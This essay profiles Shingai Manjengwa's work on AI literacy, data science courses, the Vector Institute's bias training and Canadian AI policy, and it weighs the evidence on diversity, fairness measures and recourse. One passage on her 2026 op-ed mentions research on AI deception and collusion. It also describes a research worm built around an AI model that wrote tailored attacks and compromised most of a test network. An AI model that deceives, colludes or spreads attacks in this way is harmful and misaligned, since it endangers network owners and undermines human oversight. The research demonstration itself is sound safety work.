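# Shingai Manjengwa on AI literacy, responsible AI and inclusion

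## Manjengwa's career and her attempt to open up technical education

Shingai Manjengwa is a data scientist and educator who grew up in Harare, Zimbabwe, and works in Canada. She leads AI education at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and previously ran technical education at the Vector Institute, a similar institute in Toronto. She also founded Fireside Analytics, a Toronto company that sells training in data and AI, so she has a commercial interest in demand for such training. Much of her teaching is for people with no technical background, including office workers, policymakers, teenagers and young children.

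Manjengwa came from data science, the practice of collecting, preparing and analysing data to answer questions or support decisions. For example, a supermarket might use its till records to decide how much bread to order. The analysis may involve a machine learning model, a program that learns its behaviour from example data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. AI literacy means understanding AI well enough to recognise it, use it, judge its outputs and decide where to use it. It doesn't require the ability to build a model. Responsible AI means building and using AI with attention to fairness, safety, privacy and accountability. Manjengwa's early courses were mostly about data science, and AI literacy became a larger part of her work later, as AI spread.

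### From shop tills to teaching

Manjengwa had no technical training when she graduated from the University of Cape Town with a commerce degree, majoring in politics, philosophy and economics. She then found a job analysing point-of-sale data, the records from shop tills, for retailers and for manufacturers such as Johnson & Johnson and Colgate. The work required SQL, the standard language for getting data out of databases, which she learned from colleagues, from the manual and by testing things. In an interview at the WISE education summit, Edugist's *Pockets of excellence of people are breaking barriers at the frontier*, she recalled that nobody was talking to her about pedagogy. According to Gormely (2022), in *Vector’s Shingai Manjengwa named one of Ryerson DMZ’s Women of the Year*, a profile on her then employer's website, she also took questions to the developers, linked their answers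 to the client's business and explained the result to the people who had to use it. She said that "after all these years" she was "still a translator".

She moved to Canada in 2013. According to IBM Skills Network's *Shingai Manjengwa*, she completed a master's in business analytics at New York University's Stern School of Business in 2014 and founded Fireside the following year. She had intended it as a consultancy that would write reports on clients' datasets. But clients wanted to know how she had reached her conclusions as much as the conclusions themselves, and a chance meeting with people from IBM led her to write teaching material for Cognitive Class, IBM's online learning platform. She taught the subject the way she had learned it, breaking each task into its basic ideas, assuming no prior knowledge and building the lesson around a case from working life.

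A reasonable argument for teaching this way is that beginners who start from a manager's decision can see what each technical step is for, while those who start from programming syntax have to take that on trust. Manjengwa believes her courses appeal to professionals because of the case studies and her sympathy for people who learn under pressure at work. She may be right, but popularity is weak evidence for a teaching method, since people sign up before they have experienced the teaching. A comparison with learners who took the same material in a conventional form would be a better test.

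In 2020 Manjengwa was a technical education specialist at Vector and still chief executive of Fireside, according to Startupfest's *Shingai Manjengwa*. The biography is on the startup conference's 2019 website, but event organisers overwrite old biographies, and this one calls her "this year's" winner of an award that she received in 2020 from the Public Policy Forum, a Canadian think tank. By 2021 she was Vector's director of professional development and technical education, according to ARMA Canada's *Shingai Manjengwa*, and she still directed professional development there in March 2022. She told Edugist that at Fireside her own speed had limited how much she could produce. Vector gave her access to more than 600 researchers, working on topics that no one person could master.

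Shingai Manjengwa was head of AI education at ChainML, a Toronto AI company, by 18 October 2023, according to Big Data Toronto's *Shingai Manjengwa* (2023). ChainML was developing Theoriq, a system through which independent developers could deploy AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), and later renamed itself Theoriq. According to a more recent biography, Startupfest's *Shingai Manjengwa*, she leads AI education at Mila and sits on Theoriq's board. The biographies from her time at Mila give no start date. Sources also differ on her role at Fireside: Public Policy Forum's *Shingai Manjengwa* describes her as its past chief executive, while a 2026 listing for the company's workshops describes her as founder and chief executive.

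### The online courses

Her broadest course, BigDataUniversity's *Data Science 101* on Cognitive Class, is an introduction for complete beginners. Practitioners talk about how they entered the field, what they do in a day and which tools they use. Later modules cover how a company should start with data science, how to recruit for it and how to structure the final report. The course takes about 11 hours and has no prerequisites. Learners can start at any time, audit it as often as they like and earn a certificate.

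The course page also defines data science as "ethically acquiring, engineering, analyzing, visualizing and ultimately monetizing data". In a 2019 talk at Startupfest, Manjengwa used a definition that likewise begins with acquiring data ethically. The order matters because careful analysis does not make up for a company having had no right to collect the data. Ending with monetization is more limiting, since a hospital or a tax office may analyse data with no intention of making money from it. A person who wants to question an automated decision also needs skills that a business course has little reason to teach. The definition suits employees and job seekers, who were the audience for most of the early material.

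Her privacy course, Fireside Analytics' *Data Privacy Fundamentals*, comes closer to the concerns of responsible AI. It examines five data breaches from 2012 to 2015. The Canadian case, a breach of student loan records, exposed personal information about more than half a million people. The breach at the American retailer Target involved 40 million payment cards and personal details of 70 million customers, while the one at Doritex, a much smaller American firm, exposed the social security numbers of just over 500 job applicants. The other two breaches were at Home Depot and the British company Think W3. Learners also study Canada's main private-sector privacy law and "Privacy by Design", Ann Cavoukian's seven principles for building privacy into a system from the start. The course covers how someone might hack a colleague's password, and in the exam learners must justify their decisions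 about the ethical questions this raises.

Fireside Analytics' *Digital Analytics & Regression* is a six-hour course for people who want to do an analysis themselves. Its introduction compares data science to a triathlon, in which programming is the cycling, mathematics and statistics are the swimming, and communication and knowledge of the business are the running. An athlete who excels at one can learn the other two. This is an argument for letting people in from other fields, and it describes Manjengwa's own career fairly well.

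In an exercise called "CEO vs CMO", the learner chooses a name for a new cloud-based technology. SkillUp Online's *Digital Analytics & Regression* has the learner first state the business objective and a hypothesis, then decide which data could test it. The data come from Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a term. The learner loads them into R, a programming language for statistics, plots them and fits a linear regression. In its simplest form, this is the straight line *y = a + bt* that lies closest to the points, where *y* is search interest, *t* is time and the slope *b* estimates how fast interest is rising or falling. Finally, the learner makes a recommendation to the people who have to choose. The learner sees a whole analysis, including its weak point, which is that search interest measures attention and a good product name needs more than that.

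Terms of access vary by provider. Fireside describes its supplementary material on Cognitive Class as free. SkillUp Online, a commercial training site, offers the regression course with mentoring that depends on the buyer's payment plan. It also charges $239 for its *Data Privacy Fundamentals*, which includes support from a mentor and has the same title and number of case studies as Manjengwa's course.

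### The school credit, the children's book and the family workshops

Fireside also took the case-study method into schools. Its Grade 12 course (Ontario course code IDC4U) combines business studies, programming and statistics. Fireside Analytics' *High School Data Science* (2018) offers live tutors for technical questions and urges students to understand lines of code instead of memorising them. Its pitch to families is largely about jobs, and it cites salaries of roughly US$70,000 to $150,000 for experienced data scientists. Students who complete every module earn a credit towards the Ontario high school diploma. By 2019 three private high schools in the province also offered the curriculum.

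The course is entirely online and open to international students. Under Fireside Analytics Academy's *Terms and Conditions*, it is for students in grades 10 to 12, those under 18 need a parent's authorisation, and adults may enrol, but only to acquire the skills. The academy gives no refunds.

Manjengwa's biographies often describe this as Canada's first high school data science course to pass ministry inspection. According to the Government of Ontario's *Private schools*, the province inspects every private high school that wants to grant diploma credits. Inspectors examine course outlines, visit classes and review students' work to check that instruction and assessment meet provincial requirements, and the province can withdraw the right to grant credits. The province does not license, accredit or endorse private schools. The inspection therefore supports the claim that the credit was genuine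 and the teaching met the provincial standard at the time, but it does not show how many students took the course or what they did afterwards.

The children's book, *The Computer and the Cancelled Music Lessons*, illustrated by Marilyne Cormier, came out in 2019. *Start learning today* (Brody, 2019), a local television item from September that year, described it as recently released. Manjengwa's biographies give the age range as 5 to 12. In the story, a student uses data to solve a problem at school, according to *Introduce Kids to Data Science* (Dawn, 2019), a promotional post on a parenting blog. The premise again follows the case-study method, using a problem that a seven-year-old might care about.

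Fireside's courses have moved from data science to AI. *Fireside Analytics*, its 2026 listing on Our Kids, advertises live online workshops for ages 10 and up. A single session costs $40 for a whole household and requires no experience, and there is also a $950 programme. In her message to parents, Manjengwa writes of "AI Socialization", meaning embedding AI literacy, governance and responsible use in schools, policies and workplaces. She compares AI to electricity in the last century. The household price is low for live teaching, but families still have to pay it, and they also need a computer, an internet connection and a free evening.

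### What she asked of employers

Teaching newcomers does little for them if employers will not hire them or use their skills, and in 2019 Manjengwa raised that problem with two business audiences. On 2 May she had a fifteen-minute slot at the Strata Data Conference in London. According to the abstract (O'Reilly, 2019), data can raise profits and cut costs only if teams have the skills to recognise opportunities and take part in data projects. Manjengwa was to explain how business leaders could build those skills across an organisation's levels and functions, drawing on her experience with online learners, high school students and college graduates starting a second career. This is an early version of her case for AI literacy. A specialist team can build a good model and still fail if the sales or finance staff cannot tell which of their problems it might help with.

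At Startupfest the same year, she advised employers to write job descriptions around projects and to consider people who taught themselves. Such a description sets out the problem the new employee will work on, and an applicant can respond with similar work. A list of required degrees would have excluded the younger Manjengwa before anyone looked at what she could do. However, the employer then has to judge the work, and a short course certificate is little help with that. The privacy course, for example, requires 60% overall to pass, and its exam allows several attempts at each question.

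### How far the courses reach

Nearly every biography of Manjengwa gives the size of her audience. O'Reilly's *Shingai Manjengwa* (2019) put it at over 300,000 registered learners in May 2019. The figure was 350,000 by that October, 450,000 in 2020 and over 500,000 in 2021. More recent biographies still give over 500,000, so either growth slowed sharply or people stopped updating the number. A registered learner is someone who has signed up for an online course, whether or not they finish it, but later biographies describe the courses as "reaching" or "engaging" 500,000 learners, which suggests more than signing up.

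IBM's public counters give a partial check.

| Course | Stated effort | Enrolments on Cognitive Class | Reviews there | Count elsewhere on IBM's sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Science 101 | 11 hours | 181,000+ | 17,700+ | 151,080 |
| Data Privacy Fundamentals | 3 hours | 18,400+ | 2,010+ | 17,800 |
| Digital Analytics & Regression | 6 hours | 5,160+ | 620 | 6,220 |

IBM's two catalogues give different enrolment counts. The second shows about 30,000 fewer for BigDataUniversity's *Data Science 101* and about 1,000 more for Fireside Analytics' *Digital Analytics & Regression*. On the Cognitive Class figures, the three courses total about 205,000 enrolments, roughly two-fifths of the headline number. Other courses and platforms may well account for the rest. Her biographies mention Coursera, a large commercial course platform, but the obvious candidate there, IBM's *What is Data Science?*,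 lists two other instructors, so its 1.3 million enrolments are no evidence of her reach. Enrolment totals may also count someone who takes all three courses three times.

Even so, the hundreds of thousands of sign-ups for introductory material show that many people wanted to know what data science was and thought they might be able to learn it. There are about a tenth as many reviews as enrolments, with average ratings between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5. This suggests that a fair number of people got far enough to form an opinion and liked what they found, though people who gave up early are probably less likely to leave a rating.

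Registration figures don't show how many people finished a course. Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente, in *The MOOC Pivot* (2019), analysed the open online courses that Harvard and MIT ran on the platform edX between 2012 and 2018. About half of the people who registered never entered the course, and in 2017–18 only about 3% of participants completed. Among those who had paid for a verified certificate, the rate was 46%. If 3% held for Fireside's courses, 500,000 registrations would mean about 15,000 completions. I would not rely on that estimate, since Manjengwa's courses take hours where university courses often take weeks, and short courses are easier to finish. Completion rates also leave out beginners who wanted only one module and finished it. But the gap between registering and finishing is usually so wide that the number of registrations can't be treated as the number of people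 trained.

Who finishes a course matters just as much to someone who wants to open the field to outsiders. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente found that growth in participation had come almost entirely from richer countries. *Democratizing Education?* (2015), by John Hansen and Reich, found that Americans taking Harvard and MIT courses tended to live in wealthier and better-educated neighbourhoods than average, and that those from more advantaged backgrounds were more likely to earn a certificate. Free access can therefore still favour people who are already advantaged. Manjengwa's courses may have done better. She has learners in Nigeria, elsewhere in Africa and in Asia, and some have told her that the courses helped them change careers. Completion figures broken down by country and previous education would show how common such cases are.

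## Bias in AI systems and who gets to build them

Manjengwa's own courses are mostly for beginners, but her department at the Vector Institute also trained people who were already building AI systems. One of its courses covered algorithmic bias, in which an automated system systematically disadvantages one group of people. For example, a face recognition system might work well on light skin and badly on dark skin.

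### The Bias in AI programme

In February 2021, the Vector Institute launched Bias in AI, a five-week online programme for small and medium-sized companies (Vector Institute, 2021). It covered natural language processing, which deals with text, and computer vision, which deals with images. Woods (2022) wrote in *Bias in AI Program*, an article on Vector's website, that such companies were increasingly using AI but found it hard to keep up with research on reducing bias.

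Canada's National Research Council helped fund the programme through its Industrial Research Assistance Program, which supports smaller firms. According to Vector Institute's *Unlock responsible AI solutions*, a company paid $500 plus tax for up to three employees. It had to send at least two so colleagues could work on problems together. Only technical staff who had already built neural networks, the kind of model behind most modern AI, could register.

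At the launch, Manjengwa said it was vital for these companies to learn to address biases that "can generate unfair outcomes and erode trust". In *Beating bias*, an article from the Toronto innovation hub MaRS, she gave the example of someone who uploads a photo of a strange mole to a health care platform, where a faulty model classifies it as harmless. If the mole is a melanoma, the patient loses the time when treatment works best. She also said that developers need not use the excuse that "it's nobody's fault, we didn't know".

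The article credits Manjengwa's team with creating the course. Sayyed Nezhadi, a Vector researcher and doctoral candidate, taught it at the launch with teaching assistants and guest speakers. Manjengwa led the department and spoke for the programme, but her part in writing the lessons is unclear.

The first run filled up before it began. Eighteen people from six companies took part in a later run between February and April 2022. In workshops and assignments, they trained a text generator based on the early language models GPT-2 and BERT and looked for what made its output biased. They did the same with an image classifier, then tried techniques for reducing the bias in both. Each company finished with a capstone project on its own business.

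Armilla, which checks the quality of other companies' machine learning models, used its project to test whether the men and women in one personnel dataset were getting a fair share of promotions. Its team tried several corrections, including retraining the model. EthicalAI, a consulting company, worked on face datasets. It used a generative model to produce variations of existing photographs, so that it could add more of the kinds of face a dataset lacked. Its co-founder Thor Jonsson liked that nobody had to label each picture as a man or a woman.

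The weak point of this method is the generator, which was also trained on a collection of images. In a 2026 interview with Radio France Internationale, republished as allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026), Manjengwa said that an AI trained only on pictures of light-skinned people may be unable to depict someone with dark skin. Synthetic faces can therefore balance the numbers in a dataset and still be poor likenesses of the people missing from it.

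Both companies praised the course to Woods, but the article includes no before-and-after measure of bias for either project. The participants learned the techniques and tried them on real problems, but it is unclear whether their customers ended up with fairer systems. Applications have since closed. Vector has also released UnBias-Plus, a free tool that flags biased language in writing and training data and suggests neutral wording, according to BetaKit's *Vector Institute launches open-source AI bias detector*.

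### How bias gets into a system

The best-known way bias enters AI systems is through their training data. MaRS reports that IBM's facial recognition products identified gender correctly for 97% of light-skinned subjects but 78% of dark-skinned ones, because the training data had too few photos of racialized people. Companies often know that their data is lopsided and use it anyway because collecting a new dataset is expensive.

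Labels are a less obvious source of bias. A label is the answer attached to each training example, such as "hired" or "committed a crime", and it often stands in for something that nobody recorded. A hiring model trained on past decisions learns whom recruiters chose, which may differ from who would have done the job well. Ulrich (2026), in *The good, the bad and the biased*, lists some biases that such a tool can learn, including preferring men, certain universities or "Canadian" experience, and penalizing employment gaps caused by parental or disability leave.

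Other bias comes from design, which starts before anyone writes code. If an employer asks for a degree that the job doesn't need, even an accurate screening tool will reject capable people. Wendy Cukier, who founded the Diversity Institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, told Ulrich that this disproportionately excludes Indigenous applicants. Attempts to fix a system can also introduce bias. When OpenAI filtered sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2, the model produced fewer images of women overall.

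Finally, people can add to the bias when they use the system. Ulrich cites a study in which managers were more likely to mirror a hiring tool's bias than to correct it, so having a person make the final decision is weaker protection than it seems. In policing, the American program PredPol used past records to suggest where officers should patrol. More patrols in a neighbourhood can lead to more arrests there, and those arrests then enter the records and appear to confirm the program's suggestions.

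### A hiring example

A company that suspects bias has to measure it. A fairness measure is a number used to compare how a system treats different groups, such as the share of each group it selects. In this invented example, an employer has 100 applicants from group A, 50 of them qualified, and 100 from group B, 30 of them qualified. A model picks whom to interview. The last column shows group B after the employer adjusts the model to find more of B's qualified applicants.

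| | Group A | Group B | Group B, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants picked | 40 | 18 | 24 |
| Other applicants picked | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Share of all applicants picked | 50% | 25% | 31% |
| Share of qualified applicants picked | 80% | 60% | 80% |

The original model treats group B worse on two measures of fairness, equal opportunity and statistical parity. After the adjustment, qualified people in either group have the same 80% chance of being selected, which satisfies equal opportunity. But the model still selects 50% of group A and only 31% of group B, so it fails statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates.

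More careful engineering would not remove the conflict. Suppose a share *q* of a group is qualified, and the model picks a share *t* of its qualified members and a share *f* of its unqualified members. The group's selection rate is *qt + (1 − q)f*. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, their selection rates differ by the gap in *q* multiplied by *(t − f)*. If group A's values of *t* = 80% and *f* = 20% applied to everyone, the model would pick 38% of group B, 12 points below group A. The difference disappears only if the groups are equally qualified or the model picks unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones.

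Someone therefore has to choose between equal selection rates and equal opportunity. To reach a 50% selection rate in group B, the employer would have to interview at least 20 unqualified people. Cutting group A's rate to 31% instead would mean turning away at least 19 qualified applicants. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) says that the choice of fairness method depends on the application, the project's priorities and the system's constraints. It should also depend on how far the employer trusts its definition of "qualified". If that definition included an unnecessary degree, group B may have had many more than 30 suitable people, and the gap in selection rates was a useful warning. If the definition was sound, the case for equal opportunity is stronger.

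A personnel manager can follow this arithmetic without knowing how to build a model, and is better placed than an engineer to judge whether the job needs a degree. This is a good argument for AI literacy outside technical teams. Armilla's chief executive, Dan Adamson, praised the Vector course for covering governance and business ethics because bias is "not just a technical problem". But the course admitted only technical staff, so the manager who would have to defend the choice could not attend.

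### What she has said about women and Black people in technology

In March 2022, DMZ, a start-up incubator in Toronto, named Manjengwa among its 46 inaugural Women of the Year. She told Gormely that the recognition was for all the women in tech who were "building things, finding solutions, and chipping away at challenges". She added, "Increasing participation of women expands our solution space and enhances our problem-solving capacity."

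That last sentence is about results, and is close to the argument that mixed teams notice harms that others miss. A separate argument is that technology jobs are good jobs and everyone deserves a fair chance at them. People also argue that newcomers are more likely to enter a field where they can see role models like themselves.

Manjengwa has said little on record about role models. She comes closest in sharing the award with other women, but it was Gormely who wrote that Manjengwa's teaching had opened doors for others that were once closed to her. Manjengwa has also said little on record about Black people in technology as such, and the DMZ profile contains nothing from her on the subject. In the 2026 interview she said that everyone should have a place at the AI table, because bringing people together makes for fairer policies and technologies. She also praised the Deep Learning Indaba,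 which brings together African AI specialists. Those remarks concern Africa's part in AI, not the position of Black workers in Canada.

Her most practical contribution on access to jobs is her 2019 advice that employers consider self-taught candidates. There is plenty of evidence that access is unequal. Women made up 26% of new hires into American AI roles in 2025, compared with 50% of hires into other roles, according to LinkedIn figures collected by WomenTech Network. They were 34.3% of the country's AI professionals on LinkedIn. The gap is widest in leadership, according to CIO Dive's summary of the same research.

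The longer trend is more encouraging. According to the World Economic Forum's *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025), the gender gap in AI talent on LinkedIn narrowed in 74 of 75 economies between 2018 and 2025. But progress in the United States could stall if women's share of new hires stays below their share of existing professionals. The two American percentages may count slightly different jobs, so the comparison is only a warning sign.

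The Canadian figures cover technology work in general. *Canada's Got Tech Talent* (2025), by The Dais, a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, reports that in the 2021 census women held 30% of technology jobs in the federal government and 22% in the rest of the workforce. The institute's earlier *Diversity of Canada's Tech Workers* (2024) found that men in the field earned an average of $20,000 a year more than women, up from $7,200 in 2016. Members of visible minorities were more likely than other Canadians to work in technology but earned less, averaging $78,800 compared with $93,000, according to Decoder.ca's *Canada's Tech Workforce Study Exposes Gender and Racial Pay Gaps* (2024). These averages don't account for age or type of job, which may explain some of the difference.

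Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) reports that Black workers are better represented in some fast-growing technology occupations, but have lower incomes and are underrepresented in software and management roles. The CanAfro Research Institute's *Being Black in AI* (2026), which volunteers produced without funding, examines the place of Black communities in Canada's AI labour market and policies.

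### Do more diverse teams build fairer systems?

The case for fair access would stand even if women and Black engineers wrote the same code as everyone else, but the claim about results needs its own evidence. Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara (2020), in *No computation without representation*, argued that a lack of diverse perspectives had been at the root of unfair treatment in data and algorithms, and that diversifying computing should be a core priority of the field. The claim about results was tested directly the same year.

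Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, had about 400 machine learning engineers each build a model to predict people's mathematics scores from details on a job application. The researchers randomly gave some engineers representative training data and others data from a skewed sample. Some engineers with skewed data also received a reminder about bias, and others received both the reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting it. The models then predicted the scores of 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew.

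Skewed data caused most of the bias. The researchers found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased code. Only about 5% of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, which was too few to learn much about them in particular.

One result does support Manjengwa's remark about problem-solving. Two men's models tended to make the same mistakes, and predictions became more accurate when a man's were averaged with a woman's. If two models' errors have equal variance *σ²* and correlation *ρ*, averaging their predictions gives an error variance of *σ²(1 + ρ)/2*. Averaging gains nothing when the models make identical mistakes (*ρ* = 1) and halves the variance when their mistakes are unrelated (*ρ* = 0). This benefit comes from combining different people's work and doesn't require any of them to be less biased than the others. However, the greater accuracy may or may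 not make a system fairer.

In the experiment, engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most recipients failed to follow its advice and built worse models than engineers who had received only the reminder. The Vector programme's five weeks of supervised practice might work better than a handout, though Cowgill and colleagues did not test a course.

*Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021) argues that this set-up limits what anyone can conclude about diversity, because the researchers had already chosen the task and the data. In a real company, the team makes many of those decisions, and a colleague from an affected group might question them. The paper also warns against expecting diversity to solve every problem.

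Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) studied this earlier stage in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*. They gave 27 pairs of software students a list of proposed features for a bank's AI lending system. Eight features promoted fairness, and eight threatened it, including extra scrutiny for applicants from low-income neighbourhoods. Pairs with at least one LGBTQ member made an average of 6.92 clearly pro-fairness decisions out of a possible 16, against 6.50 for the other pairs. The pairs with an LGBTQ member rejected more of the harmful features (5.23 against 4.29) but gave top priority to fewer of the helpful ones (1.69 against 2.21).

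The paper's title overstates these results. The difference is less than half a decision per pair, in a sample the researchers considered too small for statistical testing. They also chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation after the sessions, when they saw that it divided the pairs fairly evenly. Because a pair of two LGBTQ students counted as diverse, the comparison partly measures whether LGBTQ students were present rather than how mixed the pair was.

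Practitioners are more confident about the benefits of diversity. De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes interviewed 25 professionals on four AI projects at a software company operating in Brazil and Portugal. The interviewees said diversity helped teams spot bias, empathise with users and question assumptions. These accounts are plausible, but interviews can't show whether the resulting systems were fairer.

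There is more direct evidence that it matters who tests a system than that it matters who writes it. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) is about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from an AI model. It cites earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. A company that tests a chatbot only on outsiders may therefore underestimate the harm. But even the people affected by an error cannot always detect it. In Manjengwa's melanoma example, a patient cannot tell that the reassuring answer is wrong. To find that fault, developers need to check the error rate for each skin colour, using photographs with confirmed diagnoses across the full range.

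## Public fear of AI, guardrails and the right to challenge a decision

Errors like the one in the melanoma example give people some reason to fear AI. Manjengwa discussed that fear with Edward Greenspon in *Shingai Manjengwa on why we shouldn't fear AI*, an episode of the policy podcast WONK. According to Public Policy Forum, which produces WONK, she explained in simple terms how AI works, what kinds of challenges it presents and why people shouldn't fear its future. That wording is the forum's, and its summary gives no more detail. The episode probably dates from the winter of 2023–24, since Manjengwa was then at ChainML and the forum lists the interview with others on Google's deal over Canadian news and the launch of the Professional Women's Hockey League.

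She returned to the podcast in the autumn of 2026 to talk to a new host, Michael Serapio, about how Canadians need to get ready for AI. The episode probably appeared in early November. WONK comes out on Thursdays, and Public Policy Forum's *Podcasts*, which lists the newest episodes first, puts hers three places above one that Pod Engine's *Wonk* dates to 15 October.

### How she explains AI and its dangers

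Manjengwa's fullest statements on the subject in her own words come from 2026. In the Radio France Internationale interview republished by allAfrica, she said she wanted people to understand AI as if they were sitting around a fire, which is how Fireside got its name. She also said young people need to hear that AI can give wrong answers, that it isn't their friend and that it is mathematics.

This helps protect people from the common mistake of trusting a chatbot's answer because it sounds confident. A chatbot composes an answer by calculating which words are likely to come next, given the text it learned from, so a false answer can sound as confident as a true one. A teenager who knows this has a reason to check the answer. But people learn little about how dangerous AI is from hearing that it is mathematics. An aircraft's autopilot is also mathematics, and passengers still need someone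 to make sure it works.

In the same interview she again compared AI to electricity, which societies learned to use safely across different cultures and languages. With AI, she said, they must again govern and regulate, and also educate people. The comparison supports regulation at least as strongly as education, because children learn not to poke things into sockets but also depend on fuses, wiring codes and inspectors. It is weaker on the pace of change, because AI's behavior changes from year to year, unlike that of household current.

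In *Six key takeaways from Canada’s AI strategy*, an op-ed of 12 June 2026 about the federal government's new strategy, Manjengwa (2026) warned that if people lose control of AI agents with access to critical infrastructure, "nothing else in the strategy will matter". She cited research on deception and collusion by AI systems, and warnings from leading AI companies about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.

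Her most concrete example was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute had built one around a free AI model to show that it was possible. The worm analysed each target and wrote an attack to suit it. In a week it compromised nearly three quarters of a test network. Some of the security flaws it exploited had become public only after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have learned attacks on them in training.

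Manjengwa's main complaint was that the strategy set aside only $50 million, about 2% of a package worth more than $2.3 billion, to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute. She called safety a public good that perhaps only government will pay for. If a piece of safety research costs $10 million and is worth $1 million to each of 50 companies, it is worth $50 million in total, but no company would gain by paying for it alone. Companies have reasons to fund some safety work, such as avoiding lawsuits, so the argument is strongest for research whose benefits are widely shared.

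She also noted that the UK had launched its institute with £100 million, or about C$170 million, more than three times the Canadian sum. The comparison is between a launch budget and money to expand an existing institute. The UK has about 69 million people to Canada's 42 million, so the gap per person is closer to two to one. A note above the op-ed discloses that the strategy funds Mila, her employer, so she has an interest in how the government divides the money.

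Manjengwa thinks Canada should contribute to the European Union's AI rules instead of writing its own from scratch, because she believes a standard that binds nobody abroad mostly burdens Canadian companies. She wrote that the EU's code of practice "mandates real, evidence-based audits". That overstates the code's force, because AI companies choose whether to sign it, although the EU's AI Act is binding.

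The op-ed is compatible with telling people not to be afraid of AI. Manjengwa named aviation as a field that society governs through research, regulation and accountability. Passengers can board a plane calmly because other people have taken the dangers seriously. But that calm is justified only if the safeguards exist, and she argued that Canada had not yet funded enough of them.

### Guardrails and a refused loan

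Guardrails are limits on what an AI system may do, or on how a company may use it. In 2024 Manjengwa joined a panel on guardrails at Elevate, a Canadian technology festival. Elevate advertised the panel as a discussion of how regulation and ethical practice could make AI a force for good without holding back innovation. The advertisement doesn't include her views.

Her other appearance that autumn, on 24 October, was a half-hour unscripted conversation about what happens when guardrails fail. She spoke with Alistair Croll, co-founder of FWD50, a conference on technology in government. They discussed recourse, a practical way for a person to challenge an automated decision and have it corrected. According to *AI, rights and recourse* (2024), FWD50's description of the session, automated loans are fast and convenient until a lender refuses someone without an explanation. People therefore need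 a way to take an unfair decision to an ombudsman or a member of staff.

Suppose a lender's software refuses a woman a loan because her credit file contains three missed payments by someone else with the same name. She needs to be told that software made the decision, or she may assume that a loan officer considered her case. She also needs specific reasons, because "Insufficient credit score" wouldn't help her, while a list of the missed payments would let her see that they aren't hers.

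Next, she needs a review by a person with the time to look at her bank statements and the authority to overturn the refusal. An employee who sees only the software's score may repeat its mistake, like the managers who mirrored a hiring tool's bias. Finally, the lender has to correct the decision and get the false entries removed from her file, or the next lender will refuse her too. The first lender should also check whether the same mix-up has affected customers who never complained.

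FWD50 raised a difficulty with the right to challenge a decision. People whom a lender rightly refused can also complain, and their complaints may crowd out the genuine ones. If a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and half of each group complains, it receives 50 genuine complaints and 450 unfounded ones. If its staff can review only 100 complaints and pick them at random, they will reach about 10 of the 50 genuine ones. In general, if there are *G* genuine complaints and *U* unfounded ones, and staff can review only *K* of them, picked at random, the expected number of genuine complaints reviewed is *GK/(G + U)*.

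Charging a fee would reduce complaints, but it would deter poor applicants with good cases. Giving applicants better reasons for refusals is more promising, because some who were rightly refused will see that the facts are correct and drop the matter. The lender can also deal first with disputes over facts, such as whether the missed payments were the applicant's, which a reviewer can often settle in minutes. FWD50, however, warned that the surrounding bureaucracy will absorb any process meant to protect individuals.

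People who know that software can be wrong are more likely to question a refusal, but the woman with the mixed-up file needs a letter listing the missed payments more than she needs a course in AI literacy. Matsinhe, who directs policy at Amnesty International Canada, argues in *AI literacy as a Canadian policy imperative* that making AI literacy accessible to everyone would honour Canada's human rights commitments on education. A government could meet those commitments and still let lenders refuse people without explanation.

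### Does understanding replace fear with judgement?

Manjengwa's case for literacy as an answer to fear can be reconstructed in three steps, though she hasn't set it out this way. People cannot weigh risks and benefits they don't understand. Once they understand AI, they can judge it instead of fearing it. Informed people can then help set the rules.

People can judge some questions about AI without understanding it well, just as they can want drug companies held accountable without knowing any pharmacology. Social Media Lab's *Two-thirds of Canadians have experimented with generative AI* (2025) reports on a survey of 1,500 adults from February and March 2025. Only 38% felt confident using tools such as ChatGPT effectively, and 36% were familiar with the rules and ethics around them. Yet 67% worried that someone could use the technology to manipulate voters or interfere with democracy, and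 78% said AI companies should be accountable when their tools cause harm. So at least 42% of respondents wanted accountability without being familiar with the rules.

Understanding AI matters more for particular decisions, such as whether to rely on a chatbot's summary of a party's tax plan. It also matters at work. Kervin (2026) reports in *Only 37% of Canadians feel adequately trained on AI* that most say AI makes them more productive. Many are therefore using tools whose mistakes they may not know how to catch.

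The evidence on whether understanding replaces fear is mixed. Tech Talent, a Canadian news site, quotes the claim that Canadians will trust and use AI more as they learn more about it. It reports that 38% of Canadians say they have moderate or high knowledge of AI, compared with 52% globally, and that 47% say they can use it effectively, compared with 60% globally. But these are self-ratings, and someone who uses AI every day may feel knowledgeable because they use it so often. Their knowledge may have had little to do with why they started.

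Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel (2025) found the opposite pattern in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. They analysed data from different countries and ran six further studies, and found that people who knew less about AI were generally more open to using it. People in four surveys they also ran did not expect this. The result was not explained by differences in how capable or ethical people thought AI was, or in how much they feared its effect on humanity. Less knowledgeable people were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities. The pattern was weaker for tasks that don't seem to require those qualities.

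This finding is a problem for anyone who hopes AI literacy will speed up adoption, since people may find AI less appealing once they learn how it works. It is less of a problem for Manjengwa, who wants people to stop thinking of a chatbot as a friend. However, comparing people who know different amounts can't show how a course would change any one of them.

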